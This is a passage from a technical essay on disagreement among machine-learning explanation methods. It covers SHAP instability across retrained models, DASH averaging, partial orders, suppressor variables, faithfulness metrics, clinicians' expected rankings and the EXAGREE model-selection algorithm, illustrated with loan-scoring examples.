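To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, and counted a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets (68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%).

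The paper's introduction describes this as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. A dataset counted as unstable even if only two unimportant features swapped places at the bottom of the ranking. One of the paper's simulations is more relevant to a lender. It used 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and the top reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants.

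The survey could also miss unstable pairs. If the true share of dissenting models is 10%, a sample of 20 models detects the pair only 32% of the time, and at 15% it detects the pair 60% of the time. For this reason Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound. But the survey can also count pairs that it should not. A pair with a true share of 5% still reaches three dissenting models 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with 50 such pairs would have a 98% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why 93% of the datasets with at least 20 features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. The survey shows that some instability among correlated features is common, but 68% is neither a clear lower bound nor a measure of how often instability affects the features people look at.

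### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently and averages each feature's SHAP importance over them. They recommend at least 25 models.

Averaging alone doesn't produce ties. As with the averaged income models earlier, chance still decides which of two interchangeable features comes first. The ties come from a separate test. For two features, let D be the average difference between their attributions, s the standard deviation of that difference across models, and M the number of models. The test statistic is

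Z = |D| / (s / √M)

and the analyst reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. Suppose D is 0.04 and s is 0.2. With 25 models Z is 1, so the features tie, but with 400 models Z is 4 and one of them ranks higher. A tie therefore means that the models trained so far don't settle the order. The features may still differ in importance.

Some pairs need far more than 25 models. In one simulation, averaging 25 models cut reversals within correlated groups to below 1%, and in another it cut them from 16–19% to 3–4%. But the order of the two measures of tumour size still reversed 30% of the time with 25 models, compared with 45% for single models. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 used the same models and the order could not reverse. By the paper's formula, M ≥ 2.71 × s²/D², this pair needs about 120 models to bring reversals down to 5%.

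The full version of DASH in the companion paper on boosting adds several steps. It trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, drops the less accurate ones, and selects up to 30 that rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues compared it with simply retraining 30 models with new seeds, using the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from repeated runs:

| Data | Best single model | New seeds only | Full DASH |
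|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging independent models, and the extra steps help mainly on the harder data. Rankings are still less stable on the nonlinear data, perhaps because the models learn different interactions between features.

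In these experiments, each average covers models of a single type, so averaging can't remove the disagreement Thackshanaramana found between tree models and linear models.

### Keeping only what all good models share

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter rule, under which one feature counts as more important than another only if it is more important in every model in the Rashomon set. This rule produces a partial order, in which some pairs of features are unranked.

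Five neural networks trained on simulated data with four features illustrate the rule. The true function treats x₁ and x₂ identically, but for a chosen input, four networks gave x₂ the larger attribution and one gave it to x₁. The average attributions, 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, therefore suggest a clear order that doesn't exist in the true function. The network that favored x₁ had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to ignore it. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked because the networks disagree about them, and places both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, because all five networks do.

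The two loan models from the earlier example show how a partial order differs from an average. These are their SHAP values for the same applicant:

| | Income | Debt | Tenure | Age | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.40 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.10 | debt, income, tenure, age |
| Model 2 | +0.25 | −0.60 | −0.70 | +0.10 | tenure, debt, income, age |
| Average | +0.325 | −0.80 | −0.50 | +0.10 | debt, tenure, income, age |

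Both models rank debt above income and put age last. They disagree about tenure's position, so the partial order keeps debt above income but leaves tenure unranked relative to both. The average agrees with every comparison in the partial order, and Laberge and colleagues prove that this always holds for the averaging methods they consider. But the average also ranks tenure between debt and income, which neither model does.

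A partial order satisfies the weaker definition of faithfulness for every good model because it never contradicts any of them. DASH doesn't guarantee this. If 99 of 100 good models rank debt above tenure, DASH will probably do the same, while a partial order leaves the pair unranked. However, requiring every good model to agree may leave few comparisons when the Rashomon set is wide. The analyst also has to check the whole set, and Laberge and colleagues provide ways to do so only for additive regression (including linear models), kernel ridge regression and random forests. If the analyst checks only a sample of neural networks, training one more could always remove another comparison.

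### What the average no longer describes

An applicant whom model 1 refused wants to know what counted in that decision. The averaged attributions rank tenure above income, but model 1's attributions rank income above tenure. Laberge and colleagues note that for methods such as SHAP, averaging the models' attributions gives the same result as explaining a single model that averages their predictions, so a lender that gave the applicant the average would be explaining a model it never used.

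Reporting a tie can mislead the applicant in the same way. Suppose the lender's model uses only tax-office income (a = 0), while the average over many retrained models gives half the credit to each copy of income. An applicant discovers that their reported income was one standard deviation too low and corrects it. Based on the averaged explanation, they would expect their score to rise by 0.5, but the score won't change.

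Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and intend DASH for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average. That is sensible advice for individual decisions too. But in their example of a loan refusal, they suggest telling the borrower that income and the ratio of debt to income are jointly the main risk factors, because the two tie in the average. If the deployed model relies almost entirely on one of them, that statement is wrong about the decision, even though it is stable.

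A partial order avoids this error if the deployed model belongs to the set, because every comparison in the order also holds for that model, but it gives the applicant less information. The lender could also deploy the averaged model, so that the averaged SHAP values describe the model that makes the decisions. The lender would then have to run all the models for every application, and the order of nearly tied features could still change after retraining.

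## When an explanation conflicts with an interpretable model's own workings

When two explanations of a neural network conflict, an analyst usually has no known answer to check them against. An interpretable model seems to provide one. Anyone can read the weights of a small linear model, so an analyst may be inclined to conclude that SHAP is wrong if it ranks the features differently from the weights. Ground-truth disagreement covers both this kind of conflict and cases where an interpretable model contradicts people's expectations.

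### What the coefficients settle

The model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. Suppose the average of x₁ is 1 and the average of x₂ is 2.

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the output change per unit? (coefficients) | 3 | 1 | x₁ |
| How much does each feature add, compared with zero? | 3 | 4 | x₂ |
| How much does each feature add, compared with the average case? (SHAP) | 0 | 2 | x₂ |

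As in the two linear loan models, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. In this case x₁ is average, so its SHAP value is zero despite its larger weight. The methods differed on the lender's earlier score partly because the income ceiling put a bend in the function, but here they differ even though the function is linear. Every number in the table follows exactly from the equation, so the coefficients confirm the answer in the top row without contradicting the other two.

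The ranking by coefficients also depends on the units. If the analyst records x₂ in units ten times as large, its value of 4 becomes 0.4 and its coefficient becomes 10, so x₂ now ranks first. The model's output for every case, the contributions of 3 and 4, and the SHAP values of 0 and 2 all stay the same. A ranking by coefficients therefore means little until the features are on a comparable scale, such as standard deviations.

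A decision tree has no coefficients, and its structure doesn't determine a unique ranking of its features, so the analyst has to choose how to rank them. Suppose a tree rejects every applicant with high debt and uses income only for the rest. Debt ranks first by position in the tree, but income might rank first by how much it reduces the error. For an applicant with high debt, income plays no part in the decision.

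An interpretable model is still useful for checking whether software computes explanations correctly. SHAP with the average case as its baseline should return exactly 0 and 2 here, so a program that returns 0.5 and 1.5 is provably wrong. But the analyst has to compare the program's output with the correct SHAP values, which can be calculated from the coefficients, and not with the coefficients themselves.

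### The Adult benchmark

Li and colleagues compared post hoc explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression on the Adult data, which cover 45,222 people and 13 features. The model came from *OpenXAI* (2022), a collection of datasets, trained models and tests published by Agarwal, Ley and colleagues. Both papers treat the ranking given by the coefficients as correct, but they score the explanations differently. Li and colleagues averaged each feature's attributions over all cases and scored the resulting ranking. Agarwal and colleagues scored the explanations of 1,000 test cases one by one and then averaged the scores.

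| Method | Rank correlation, averaged attributions | Agreement on top four features, averaged attributions | Rank correlation, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.876 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.215 |
| SHAP | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.319 |
| Random ranking | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

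The plain gradient was guaranteed a top score because it ranks a logistic regression's features exactly as the coefficients do. The derivative of the predicted probability p with respect to feature j is p(1 − p)wⱼ, and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature. Li and colleagues describe the gradients' success as expected for this reason. LIME also estimates slopes, so it comes close. Gradient times Input and SHAP multiply each weight by a distance from some reference value, so their low scores mostly reflect that they measure something else.

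The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is odd, because the standard method multiplies the average gradient along the path by each feature's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient times Input does, and no other fixed baseline would reproduce the coefficients' ranking in all 1,000 cases. The benchmark's version almost certainly leaves out the multiplication and reports only the average gradient. For f at (1, 4), that would give 3 and 1 instead of 3 and 4. If so, the score is not evidence for software that includes the multiplication.

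SHAP's score is also hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness because it rises when SHAP explains a different model. When Li and colleagues compared the logistic regression's coefficients with SHAP's ranking for a neural network instead, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.75. This may mean that the neural network suits someone who expects the logistic regression's ranking, but it doesn't show how well SHAP describes either model.

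The random ranking did better than SHAP mostly by luck. It shared three of its top four features with the coefficients, while SHAP shared only two. Li and colleagues seem to have drawn a single random ranking, since it has the same scores in their comparison for the neural network. With 13 features, a random list of four matches at least three of a given four about 5% of the time. On the COMPAS data, the random ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the coefficients, compared with 0.11 for SHAP. A random order of seven features reaches that correlation only about 2% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues scored each case separately, random rankings had almost no correlation with the coefficients. SHAP also matched the top features better, scoring 0.363 to their 0.188, averaged over lists of different lengths.

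### Did the SHAP values cancel out?

Averaging could have lowered SHAP's score for a different reason. Suppose the data for f consist of two cases, (0, 0) and (2, 4). The SHAP values are −3 and +3 for x₁, and −2 and +2 for x₂. Averaging the absolute values gives 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, but averaging the signed values gives 0 for both, so the features can't be ranked. The signed averages are 0 in any linear model when the baseline is the average of the cases being explained.

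Li and colleagues kept the signs when they averaged the gradients, and presumably did the same for SHAP. They write that they averaged attributions across all cases, and mention absolute values only at the later step of ranking. Their sign agreement scores are further evidence. The decision tree they included, whose feature importances can't be negative, had the same top four features as the coefficients and the same sign for three of them, so three of those four coefficients must be positive. The gradients also had the same top four features, but none of their signs matched those of the coefficients. If Li and colleagues had averaged absolute values, the gradients would all have been positive and three would have matched.

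Even so, SHAP's low score probably comes mainly from the difference between a feature's weight and its contribution, as in the linear example, rather than from cancellation. On a synthetic dataset with 20 features, SHAP's averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the coefficients, which would be hard to explain if the averages were only what remained after cancellation. Cancellation is also impossible when each case is scored separately, as in *OpenXAI*, yet SHAP's correlation on Adult was even lower there, at 0.319.

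### Parameters, behaviour and data

"Ground truth" can refer to a model's parameters, to its behaviour when the inputs change, or to the process that produced the data. The coefficients 3 and 1 are parameters. As the change of units showed, parameters can change while the behaviour stays the same. Two neural networks can likewise compute the same function with different internal weights. SHAP and LIME use only a model's outputs, so it makes more sense to judge them by the model's behaviour. This requires specifying how the inputs change, because adding 1 to each feature of f gives a different ranking from resetting each feature to zero.

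A model's behaviour can also differ from the process that produced its data. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model may predict the outcome accurately from C and D alone. An explanation that ranks C and D first is then right about the model, but it would be scored wrong on a benchmark whose correct answer is A and B.

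To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues generate synthetic data in well-separated clusters. Within each cluster, the features are independent and a known set of them determines the outcome. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the known pattern, so the features that determine the outcome are also the ones the model relies on. However, the benchmark excludes correlated features, which are where models most often rely on features other than those that determine the outcome. A method that does well on this data may therefore still mislead people on ordinary loan records.

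Researchers often read explanations of a model as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. Some used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, or what satisfies hotel guests.

Wang and colleagues then simulated data with known relationships and tested whether SHAP and LIME correctly identified the direction of each feature's effect on the outcome and the features' order of importance. The explanations were often right on average but varied widely, and some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data but can't confirm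 them. This seems right, and it applies to coefficients as well, since reading a weight directly doesn't make it a fact about the outcome.

### Features that help without predicting anything

An accurate model may even need to rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's savings, s. The lender sees the account balance, x₁ = s + d, where d is the money left over from the last wage payment. It also knows x₂ = d. How much of the last wage is left depends on when payday was, and has nothing to do with savings or repayment. But the model

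f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = s

recovers savings exactly, and it needs x₂ to do so.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction and points out that weights of 1 and −1 make the two features appear to contribute equally, although only one of them contains the signal.

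Suppose an applicant has savings of 2 and leftover wages of 3, so the balance (x₁) is 5 and the output is 2. Compared with a baseline of zero, the balance contributes +5 and the leftover wages (x₂) contribute −3. Spending the leftover wages would lower both x₁ and x₂ by 3 and leave the output at 2, so an applicant who took the −3 as a reason to spend them before applying would gain nothing. But if the lender overstates the leftover wages by 1 through a clerical error, only x₂ changes and the output falls to 1. The attribution of −3 is therefore useful for checking records but not for advising the applicant.

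*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. An accurate model would then use age to compare a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for that age. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see age ranked near the top of the explanation and reject a good model.

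In practice a suppressor usually removes only part of the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case where the outcome is either +1 or −1. The informative feature is the outcome plus noise, and the suppressor is pure noise that correlates with the noise in the informative feature. Suppose this correlation is 0.8 and the noise has a variance of 0.8 in the informative feature and 0.5 in the suppressor. Using the suppressor then cuts the variance of the noise that obscures the outcome from 0.80 to 0.29. For the best linear model, with weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, different measures of importance give these values:

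| Measure | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the coefficient | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Increase in squared error when one scrambles the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Increase in squared error when one sets its weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

The four measures disagree even though they all describe the same two-feature linear model, whose equation is completely known. The coefficients rank the suppressor slightly above the informative feature. The two error-based measures rank the informative feature far higher but still assign the suppressor some importance. Only the covariance assigns it none, because the suppressor is unrelated to the output of the best model.

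Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and scrambling fail this test, though for Shapley values the result may depend on how one represents missing features. Haufe and colleagues consider the test necessary for most of what people want from explanations, including scientific discovery and checks by experts.

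The requirement makes more sense for claims about the outcome than for claims about the model, since an explanation that left out x₂ would hide the effect of the clerical error. Haufe and colleagues also argue that high importance for a protected attribute such as sex doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it for prediction, because the model may only be removing noise related to it. That may be a good reason to include the attribute, but if the model gives different outputs to two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex, it is still using sex in the sense that matters to an auditor.

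### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Analysts who can't read a model's parameters often test an explanation by altering the features it ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot. Agarwal and colleagues add a little random noise to the top features and measure the average change in the predicted probability. In a second test, they alter all the other features instead, and a smaller change suggests a more faithful explanation.

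These tests don't need a ground truth, but they favour one kind of explanation. The table shows how different ways of altering a single feature change the output of f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 4).

| Alteration | Change from altering x₁ | Change from altering x₂ | Ranking that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.24 on average | 0.08 on average | x₁ first |
| Set the feature to 0 | 3 | 4 | x₂ first |
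| Set the feature to its average | 0 | 2 | x₂ first |

Adding the same noise to every feature favours explanations that rank features by slope, such as the coefficients and the gradient. On the Adult logistic regression, altering the features ranked highest by the plain gradient changed the probability by 0.124, compared with 0.062 for those ranked highest by SHAP. Both tests reward sensitivity, so this result is not independent confirmation that the gradient is more faithful. Han and colleagues' tests had the same kind of bias.

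Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared measures of faithfulness for explanations of single predictions on tabular data, and found that the measures disagree. Users who rely on such measures to choose between conflicting explanations therefore also have to choose between conflicting measures. Wilming and colleagues explain that this is unsurprising because many faithfulness measures are themselves procedures for finding out which features matter, and so can be regarded as explanation methods.

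The benchmark's measures can give conflicting results. On the Adult logistic regression, the plain gradient matches the coefficients perfectly and LIME does not, but LIME scores slightly better on the measure that adds noise to the top features, at 0.126 against 0.124. Li and colleagues handle such conflicts by counting how often each method has the best score. On the neural network for the same data, the random ranking was best or tied for best on three of the eight measures, while LIME and the plain gradient were best on none. Few people would conclude that a random ranking explains the network better than LIME. Counting wins treats every measure as equally relevant, and a random ranking can, by luck, score well on several related measures at once.

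The measure should match the intended use. A lender worried about small errors in its records could reasonably test explanations by adding noise of a realistic size. To learn what set an applicant apart from the average applicant, it should replace features with their averages. Neither test would show which explanation is more faithful in general.

### Using interpretable models outright

One response to these problems is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. Li and colleagues accept the basic idea. A lender that uses f can give the applicant the whole calculation, 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The applicant can then work out what would happen if x₁ rose to 2, without choosing a baseline or trusting a separate method.

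A lender that chooses an interpretable model may lose some accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues note that complex models often predict better than simple ones, while Wang and colleagues point to newer interpretable models that can perform about as well as black boxes. Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that many people who need an explanation can't build their own model. A loan applicant, for example, has to deal with whatever model the lender chose. This limits what applicants can do about the problem, but it isn't a reason for the lender to choose a black box.

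A stronger reply is that interpretable models also have equally accurate rivals, as the linear models with two copies of income did. Suppose x₂ was exactly twice x₁ for every past borrower. Then the models

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂

both equal 5x₁ on all the past data, but their coefficients rank the features in opposite orders, even after one puts the features on a common scale. An interpretable model shows how the lender made its decision, but not that the data required the lender to decide that way.

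Suppressor variables provide another objection. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that advocates of interpretable models rarely say what one may conclude from these models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes further, saying that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. That claim is too strong, because although the suppressor makes it harder to draw conclusions about repayment from the weights, the calculation x₁ − x₂ is as easy to follow as before.

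Rudin's proposal therefore solves only part of the problem of ground-truth disagreement. It removes the need to guess what the deployed model computes, and neither objection changes that. It also makes rival models easier to compare. For the case (1, 4), which doesn't fit the pattern in the past data, f gives 7 and g gives 9. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that their outputs differ by 2x₁ − x₂, so the lender can tell which applicants the choice of model would affect. With two neural networks, the lender would have to search for those applicants by trial and error.

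## When stakeholders expect something other than what the model does

A lender can show a loan officer every weight in a linear model, and the officer may still object that tenure should count for more than debt. The officer disagrees with the model itself, so a better explanation won't settle the dispute. The lender can try to change the officer's mind, offer an explanation the officer will find more agreeable, or replace the model. The EXAGREE algorithm is designed for the third option.

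### Whose expectations differ

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) gathered examples from organisations and found that machine learning engineers were the most common audience for explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Li and colleagues suggest that these groups might expect different rankings partly because data scientists may prioritise statistical significance, while domain experts may prioritise what people in their field already know.

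Regulators care more about accuracy. An American lender that refuses credit has to disclose its main reasons, and the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Applicants need reasons specific enough to act on or dispute. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the law's 1976 amendments, which gives a short residence in the area and a recent job change as examples of useful reasons.

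Some stakeholders want a different kind of explanation, one that no ranking of features could give them. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) argue in *Explanatory pragmatism* that a good explanation gives a particular audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purpose requires. In their example of a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, the clinicians had little interest in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

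Clinicians also disagree with one another about which form of explanation they prefer. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians predictions of whether Covid-19 patients needed hospital care. They explained the predictions with a SHAP chart, rules from a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies). The clinicians generally preferred SHAP, but ratings of the Bayesian network varied with specialty and experience. Two clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three explanations. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, nurses read a chart of feature importance correctly but doubted that nursing staff would use one at work.

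*Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) separates what stakeholders know from what they need. A nurse and a physician may agree about which symptoms matter and still need different explanations. Two physicians may both want a SHAP chart but expect different features at the top. Only the two physicians have a stakeholder disagreement as defined among the four kinds of disagreement.

### Doctors' expectations and a model's ranking

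In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared paediatricians' ratings of feature importance with the SHAP ranking of their best model. They used 8,464 hospital admissions to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. Three paediatricians, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, rated the importance of the features on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings for the comparison.

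The top five features in the SHAP ranking were, in order, the child's lowest pulse, highest temperature, age, lowest diastolic pressure and cardiovascular disease. The doctors' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. The two top-ten lists shared only three features. The model's AUC was 0.987, so poor performance can't explain the difference.

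The lists may differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose immunodeficiency adds 0.5 to the predicted risk and affects 1% of children, while a common symptom adds 0.05 and affects half of them. If the effects add up, the average absolute SHAP value of a yes-or-no feature is 2bp(1 − p), where b is its effect and p is the share of children who have it. That gives 0.010 for immunodeficiency and 0.025 for the symptom, so the symptom ranks higher. But for a child who has both, immunodeficiency adds ten times as much to the predicted risk, and the doctors may have had this in mind. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning can explain the model's list, but three shared features are weak evidence for that.

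Agreement can look much higher when people judge an explanation they have already seen. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff saw 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation based on SHAP. In 96.9% of cases, they agreed at least somewhat that the explanation matched their own reasoning. It's easier to accept a list than to produce the same one unaided, but the task was also different, so we can't attribute the whole contrast with the paediatricians to seeing the explanation first.

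*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations changed clinicians' expectations. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians looked at five synthetic patients whom a model had rated as high risk, and ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three kinds of explanation one at a time and could revise their ranking after each. On average they changed the rank of 0.81 features after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. These changes are small, perhaps partly because the survey pre-filled each person's previous answers. The study had no correct ranking, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

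Seeing an explanation can change a stakeholder's expected ranking r(k), so a researcher who records the ranking afterward may partly be measuring the explanation's influence. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) avoids this by collecting expectations separately. Three analysts who review transactions rated each feature from 0 to 4, and an explanation's score was the average rating of the six features it listed. The average hides disagreement among the analysts, since ratings of 0, 2 and 4 count the same as three ratings of 2.

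Acceptance is also weak evidence that a model is right. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study accepted the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, although half of the predictions they saw were wrong. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high acceptance rate.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

Suppose a model ranks income, debt and tenure 1, 2, 3, while a loan officer expects 1, 3, 2. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The lender now has to decide what to tell the officer:

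| Explanation | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, tenure (the model's order) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income, tenure, debt (the officer's order) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income first, debt and tenure tied | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Debt, income, tenure | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Li and colleagues state as a lemma that no explanation can score 1 on both faithfulness and plausibility if Stakeholder-Machine Agreement, the correlation between the stakeholder's ranking and the model's own, is below 1. A correlation of 1 requires identical rankings, so such an explanation would have to match both the stakeholder's ranking and the model's, which differ from each other.

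The lemma doesn't say how much one has to give up. Spearman's coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two rankings, treated as vectors of ranks with the mean subtracted. The angle from the model's ranking to the officer's can't exceed the sum of the angles from each of them to the explanation. If Stakeholder-Machine Agreement is s, it follows that no explanation can score above

√((1 + s)/2)

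on both measures. For s = 0.5 the limit is 0.87, which the tied explanation reaches. For s = 0.9 it is 0.97, so a small disagreement costs little. (The appendix of *EXAGREE* offers a different formula, in which Stakeholder-Machine Agreement equals plausibility plus faithfulness minus an interaction term. It can't be right as written, because for the first explanation in the table it gives 1.5 instead of 0.5.)

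A lender shouldn't treat the two scores as interchangeable. The officer's own order gets a perfect score for plausibility but misrepresents the model, so the officer can't discover that the model relies too heavily on debt, if it does, or that debt predicts repayment better than the officer thought. The tied explanation is not false, but it leaves out the one point on which the officer and the model differ. For a refused applicant, the CFPB's rule requires faithfulness. Participants in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) also put faithfulness first when the purpose was to audit a model.

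Plausibility is more useful as a warning than as a score to raise. If a faithful explanation looks wrong to an experienced loan officer, someone should find out why. The records may contain an error, the model may be using one feature to remove noise from another, or the officer's experience may be out of date. Changing only the explanation to make it more plausible removes the warning without addressing its cause.

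### How EXAGREE searches for a model

The remaining option is to change the model until a faithful explanation of it is also plausible. EXAGREE starts with a trained reference model and a target ranking. Stakeholders can describe the ranking in ordinary language, and a language model converts the description into the required form.

The algorithm then samples models that are about as accurate as the reference model. It makes each candidate by putting a mask in front of the reference model rather than training a new one. The mask has one number for each feature and changes the inputs before they reach the model. If the error rises by no more than 5%, the masked model counts as a member of the Rashomon set. For each member, EXAGREE scrambles one feature at a time and records the increase in error as that feature's importance. This is close to Fisher and colleagues' model reliance, but uses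 the difference between the errors before and after scrambling instead of their ratio.

Suppose repayment equals 3 × income + savings plus noise with a variance of 10. The features are independent, with a variance of 1 for income and 10 for savings. The reference model has the correct weights, and a loan officer expects income to rank first. A mask that multiplies savings by 0.85 is enough:

| | Reference model | With the mask |
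|---|---|---|
| Weights of income and savings | 3 and 1 | 3 and 0.85 |
| Increase in squared error when income is scrambled | 18 | 18 |
| Increase in squared error when savings are scrambled | 20 | 17 |
| Ranked first | savings | income |
| Squared error | 10 | 10.225 |

The error rises by 2.25%, well within the tolerance.

With many features, finding such a mask by trial and error would take too long. EXAGREE therefore trains a small neural network on the sampled masks to predict the importances each mask will produce. A second component turns the predicted importances into approximate ranks that change smoothly, since true ranks jump when two features swap places. The algorithm can then calculate how a slight change to the mask would affect the correlation with the target, and adjust the mask step by step to increase that correlation.

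EXAGREE does this for 50 masks at once, because several rankings can fit the target equally well. It updates only masks that stay within the error limit. Other terms in the objective encourage variety among the masks and agreement with any signs the stakeholder has specified. At the end, EXAGREE computes the actual importances, since the network's predictions are only approximations.

There may be no good model that matches what stakeholders expect. Li and colleagues point out that if every good model relies on income more than any good model relies on savings, no good model ranks savings first. In their demonstration with a typed request, plausibility rose only from 0.49 to 0.52.

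The search also covers only part of the Rashomon set. The sampling method assumes that every good model is equivalent to some mask on the reference model, which is true for linear models whose weights are all non-zero but not in general. If the reference model adds income and savings, no rescaling of the inputs will make it multiply them. The search may therefore be unable to find a model with the ranking the officer wants, even if one exists.

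### Results on six datasets

Li and colleagues tested EXAGREE on one synthetic and five real datasets, starting from a neural network and a logistic regression for each. For the results in the table below, the target was the ranking given by the logistic regression's coefficients. The fairest comparison uses the same scrambling method before and after the search, so that only the model changes. These are the rank correlations with the target:

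| Dataset | Neural network, original | Selected | Gain | Logistic regression, original | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Synthetic | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
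| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The gains run from 0.01 to 0.19 for the neural networks and from 0 to 0.12 for the logistic regressions. Six of the twelve are smaller than the 95% margin of error the paper gives for the selected model's score. Even the larger gains can still leave a weak correlation, such as 0.25 on German Credit.

The paper's headline gains are much bigger, at up to 0.43 and 0.51. Both come from the Give Me Some Credit dataset and are averaged over several baselines, including a random ranking with a correlation of −0.24. Without the random ranking, they fall to about 0.22 and 0.21. The 0.51 also doesn't match the scores printed beside it, which give 0.45.

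Changing the explanation method would sometimes have worked better than changing the model. The plain gradient of the logistic regression already matched the target perfectly. On Give Me Some Credit, the plain gradient of the original neural network had a pairwise agreement of 0.98 with the target. With ten features, that means only one pair was out of order, which implies a rank correlation of about 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the model that EXAGREE selected. The gradient did so well because the target was itself a list of slopes, and a loan officer's expectations might look nothing like that.

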